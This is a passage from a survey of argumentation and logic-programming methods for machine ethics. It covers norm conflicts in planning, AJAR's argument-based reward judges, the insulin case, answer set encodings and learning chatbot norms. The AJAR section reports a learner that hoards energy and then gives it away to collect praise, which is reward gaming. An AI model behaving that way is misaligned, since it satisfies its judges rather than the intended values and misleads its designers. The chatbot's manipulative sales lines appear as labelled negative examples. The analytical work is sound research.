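The second and third norms conflict only at certain times. Suppose the team finishes a shelter at step 10 and so must not stop the water until step 13. If it also detects contamination at step 10 and has two steps to act, it has to break one of the norms. If it detects the contamination at step 13, it can obey both by stopping the water at step 14. A list of incompatible actions without times would treat the two cases alike. Goals can conflict with norms in the same way, since the hospital needs water from step 5 to 8.

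Some earlier planning programs treated norms as unbreakable, so they produced no plan when they could not resolve a conflict. Shams and colleagues let their program consider plans that violate a norm. The program represents the goals a plan achieves and the norms it obeys or violates as arguments, and conflicts between them as attacks. An argumentation semantics then determines which plans are justified. Shams and colleagues prefer this method to numerical utilities because rescuers using the plan, or a developer looking for a mistake, may need to understand why the program chose it.

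The earthquake is a scenario written to illustrate the method. It shows that timing can create or remove a moral conflict, but it can't show whether rescuers who receive these explanations make better decisions.

### Judges that train a learning agent

In *AJAR* (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning, 2023), argumentation supplies the rewards for agents that learn by trial and error. These agents manage the energy of simulated households, offices and a school. Four judges assess how well each agent behaved, one each for security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

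*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the thesis chapter that describes the system in detail, gives the judges' procedure:

1. Each judge has a graph of arguments for and against the claim that the behaviour was moral. It removes the arguments that do not apply in the present situation.
2. It computes the grounded extension of the arguments that remain.
3. It turns the numbers of accepted arguments for and against into a reward.
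4. The program combines the four judges' rewards into one.

In the chapter's best example of what argumentation adds, a learner hoards energy and then gives it away to earn praise for generosity. A designer could learn little from the rewards alone, which might run 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. The pattern is clear from the accepted arguments, which alternate between "stored too much energy" and "gave energy away". The designer can then add an argument that the learner hoarded energy earlier, which attacks the argument for praising the gift.

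The conversion into a reward is less transparent. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* compares five formulas. Suppose a judge's graph contains four arguments for and four against, and two for and one against are in the grounded extension. The formulas give these rewards:

| Formula | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepted arguments for, as a share of all accepted arguments for or against | 0.67 |
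| Share of the arguments for that it accepts, minus the same share for those against | 0.25 |
| Difference between the squares of the two numbers, divided by the highest total so far (here 3) | 1 |
| Start at 0.5, add 0.125 for each accepted argument for, subtract 0.125 for each against | 0.625 |
| One plus the number for, divided by one plus the number against, with a maximum of 1 | 1 |

The argumentation is the same in every row, so it doesn't determine how good the behaviour was. It also doesn't settle conflicts between the four values, because each value has its own graph, and an argument about the environment can't attack one about affordability. Separate graphs make it easy to add or remove a value, but the trade-off then depends on how the program combines the rewards. If three judges give 1 and the fourth gives 0.2, averaging gives 0.8, while taking the lowest gives 0.2.

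A third option picks one reward at random, with lower rewards more likely to be picked. With rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it has a 75 per cent chance of picking 0.1. This keeps a learner from neglecting the value on which it scores lowest, but still lets it improve on the others if a badly designed graph makes a high reward for one value impossible.

In the simulations, the agents scored above 0.9 with every formula and every way of combining rewards. They also did so when the experimenters switched judges on or off partway through. But the score is the average reward the judges gave at the end, so it measures how well the agents learned to satisfy the judges, but not whether the judges' standards were good. The scores are also on different scales, because the third formula in the table can give rewards above 1.

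The chapter uses the same simulated grid to test judges based on logic rules. Learners scored nearly 1 for affordability and security of supply, but only about 0.5 for inclusiveness. The two kinds of judge measure behaviour differently, so these scores do not show that argumentation works better. The chapter calls the work a proof of concept, and the code for *AJAR* is public.

It also does not call the method an explanation technique. The arguments explain a single reward, but a learner's behaviour may result from thousands of rewards. Chaput (2026), in *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés*, presents a project planned for 2026 and 2027 on using argumentation to build and explain reward functions. The project is meant for designers who may not be experts in AI.

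### The insulin case without arguments

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) report in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that the computer scientist Marek Sergot thinks the argumentation treatment of Hal and Carla does not work well and does not scale. His alternative, which he implemented in answer set programming, uses *defeasible conditional imperatives*, commands that apply under certain conditions and can give way to others.

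The insulin case itself lends some support to the objection. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, each of Hal's options costs somebody exactly one of the two values, life and freedom:

| Who has money | Leave the insulin | Take it | Take it and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hal's life | Carla's life | impossible |
| Only Carla | Hal's life | Carla's freedom | impossible |
| Only Hal | Hal's life | Carla's life | Hal's freedom |
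| Both | Hal's life | Carla's freedom | Hal's freedom |

Hal can simply choose the option that sacrifices the value he ranks lowest. Across the five rankings and four situations that Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider, this rule gives the same verdict as their thirteen arguments in 19 of 20 cases, if "take only if he pays" means that he takes the insulin and pays. The exception is a neutral Hal when neither person has money. The rule gives a tie there, while the arguments give the doubtful verdict that he should leave the insulin and die.

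A defender of argumentation can reply that somebody first had to work out the drawbacks of each option, and that the critical questions are a method for doing so. If Carla says that she needs her next dose sooner than Hal thinks, she is objecting to one premise, and the program can trace the effects of that objection, whereas the table would have to be redone. The table also scales poorly, since ten facts that may be true or false and five options would require 5,120 entries.

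The short logic program *use insulin*, based on Bench-Capon's discussion of the case, does without arguments in another way. It represents values as additional goals and constraints, and according to a comment in the code, the program must satisfy all of them "without argument". This works if the agent can take the insulin and pay for it. If neither person has money, no plan can save both lives, so a program with both goals has no solution unless the designer adds a ranking or drops a goal.

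### The smart speaker in a few rules

Answer set programming can also represent a conflict directly, because a rule can include conditions of the form "unless this other conclusion holds". A set of conclusions is an answer set if the rules produce that same set when the "unless" conditions are checked against it. A program may have one answer set, several or none.

The speaker's duties need at most five such rules. The table lists what would cancel each duty, assuming the facts behind that duty hold.

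| Duty | Second level: holds unless it must | Third level: holds unless it must | With the law ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the law | protect privacy or collect data | protect privacy or collect data | always holds |
| Protect privacy | comply with the law or collect data | comply with the law or collect data | as before |
| Report the threat | protect privacy | protect privacy | as before |
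| Collect data without permission | protect privacy | protect privacy or comply with the GDPR | also cancelled by complying with the law |
| Comply with the GDPR | no such duty | collect data | always holds |

These rules have two answer sets at the second level, three at the third and one when the law is ranked first. In each case, the answer sets contain the same duties as the Jiminy's stable extensions. A designer who wants only the speaker's verdicts could therefore write a few lines of code and leave out the arguments.

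The drawback is that changing the norms or their ranking means rewriting existing rules. Adding the GDPR norm changes the rule for collecting data, and ranking the law first changes three of the five rules. Each rule has to list everything that can cancel it, so whoever adds a norm for one stakeholder has to edit the rules of the others. In the Jiminy, the designer adds the norm and its incompatibilities, and the program works out the defeats. A tool could generate the "unless" conditions from a list of norms, incompatibilities and priorities, but it would do much the same work as an argumentation system.

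The two approaches are close enough that Lehtonen and colleagues use answer set programming to compute the extensions of ASPIC+. They differ more in that a designer using ASPIC+ can also choose the grounded or preferred semantics. These still give a result when each of three duties defeats the next in a cycle, whereas the corresponding rules would have no answer set.

Ethics written as a logic program still needs a way to resolve conflicts. Dyoub and colleagues describe a framework by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia that implements many ethical theories in answer set programming. It evaluates an action under one theory at a time and gives no final decision when the theories conflict.

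Defeasible logic is another option, which separates rules from their exceptions without requiring a program to build and compare whole arguments. Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, used it in two case studies to show how new information can change a moral verdict. They find the separation of rules from exceptions particularly useful but say that handling sequences of actions needs more work, a problem Shams and colleagues address with plans. A designer can also combine the approaches, as Governatori and colleagues do.

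### Where the norms come from

All these methods need somebody to supply the norms. Companies have codes of conduct, but words such as "honesty" and "empathy" are too general to determine which answers a customer service chatbot should avoid. Dyoub and colleagues therefore have a program learn more specific rules from examples that a trainer has labelled ethical or unethical.

In the illustration, the chatbot first tells a customer that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, although there is little evidence for this. The trainer labels the answer unethical, and the program forms the rule that every answer is unethical. The next answer is acceptable and has supporting evidence, so the program narrows the rule to answers without such evidence. In the third example, the chatbot says that customers will become fat without the product. This exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief,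 and the trainer labels it unethical. The fourth example exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program now has one rule against answers without supporting evidence and another against answers that spread false beliefs.

The program learned correctly from these labels, but the result doesn't match the standard that Dyoub and colleagues set at the start, which is that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is wrong. After the fourth example, the chatbot may frighten a customer as long as its answer has evidence behind it and spreads no false belief. One cause is that the label "exploits emotions" doesn't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary appeal to feelings. Dyoub and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and planned to test the chatbot in real conversations later.

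Language models could make norms much easier to supply by translating informal ones into rules, as Pardo and colleagues plan for their Dialogue Jiminy. A formal system can then check that a verdict follows from the translated norms, but not that the translation is right. Suppose a counselling service says that confidentiality gives way when a client is a threat "to herself or others", and the model leaves out "or others". The program will then keep secret a client's plan to injure her brother, even though its reasoning is valid, its conclusions are consistent and every theorem about the system still holds.

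If a model translated each norm correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight of the smart home's norms right only 66 per cent of the time. A test of such a system should therefore compare the translated norms with what the stakeholders meant, and separately compare the verdicts with what follows from the norms. A single score for correct verdicts would mix the two kinds of error and could miss mistranslations that cancel each other out.

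Explanations make some of these errors easier to find, because a stakeholder only has to check the norms in a verdict's trace. But a trace can't show a norm that the translator left out. If the users' norm on reporting threats were missing, the speaker would still have a duty to comply with the law and the GDPR. The explanations for those duties would look complete, and readers wouldn't learn from them that the users had also wanted the speaker to report a threat.
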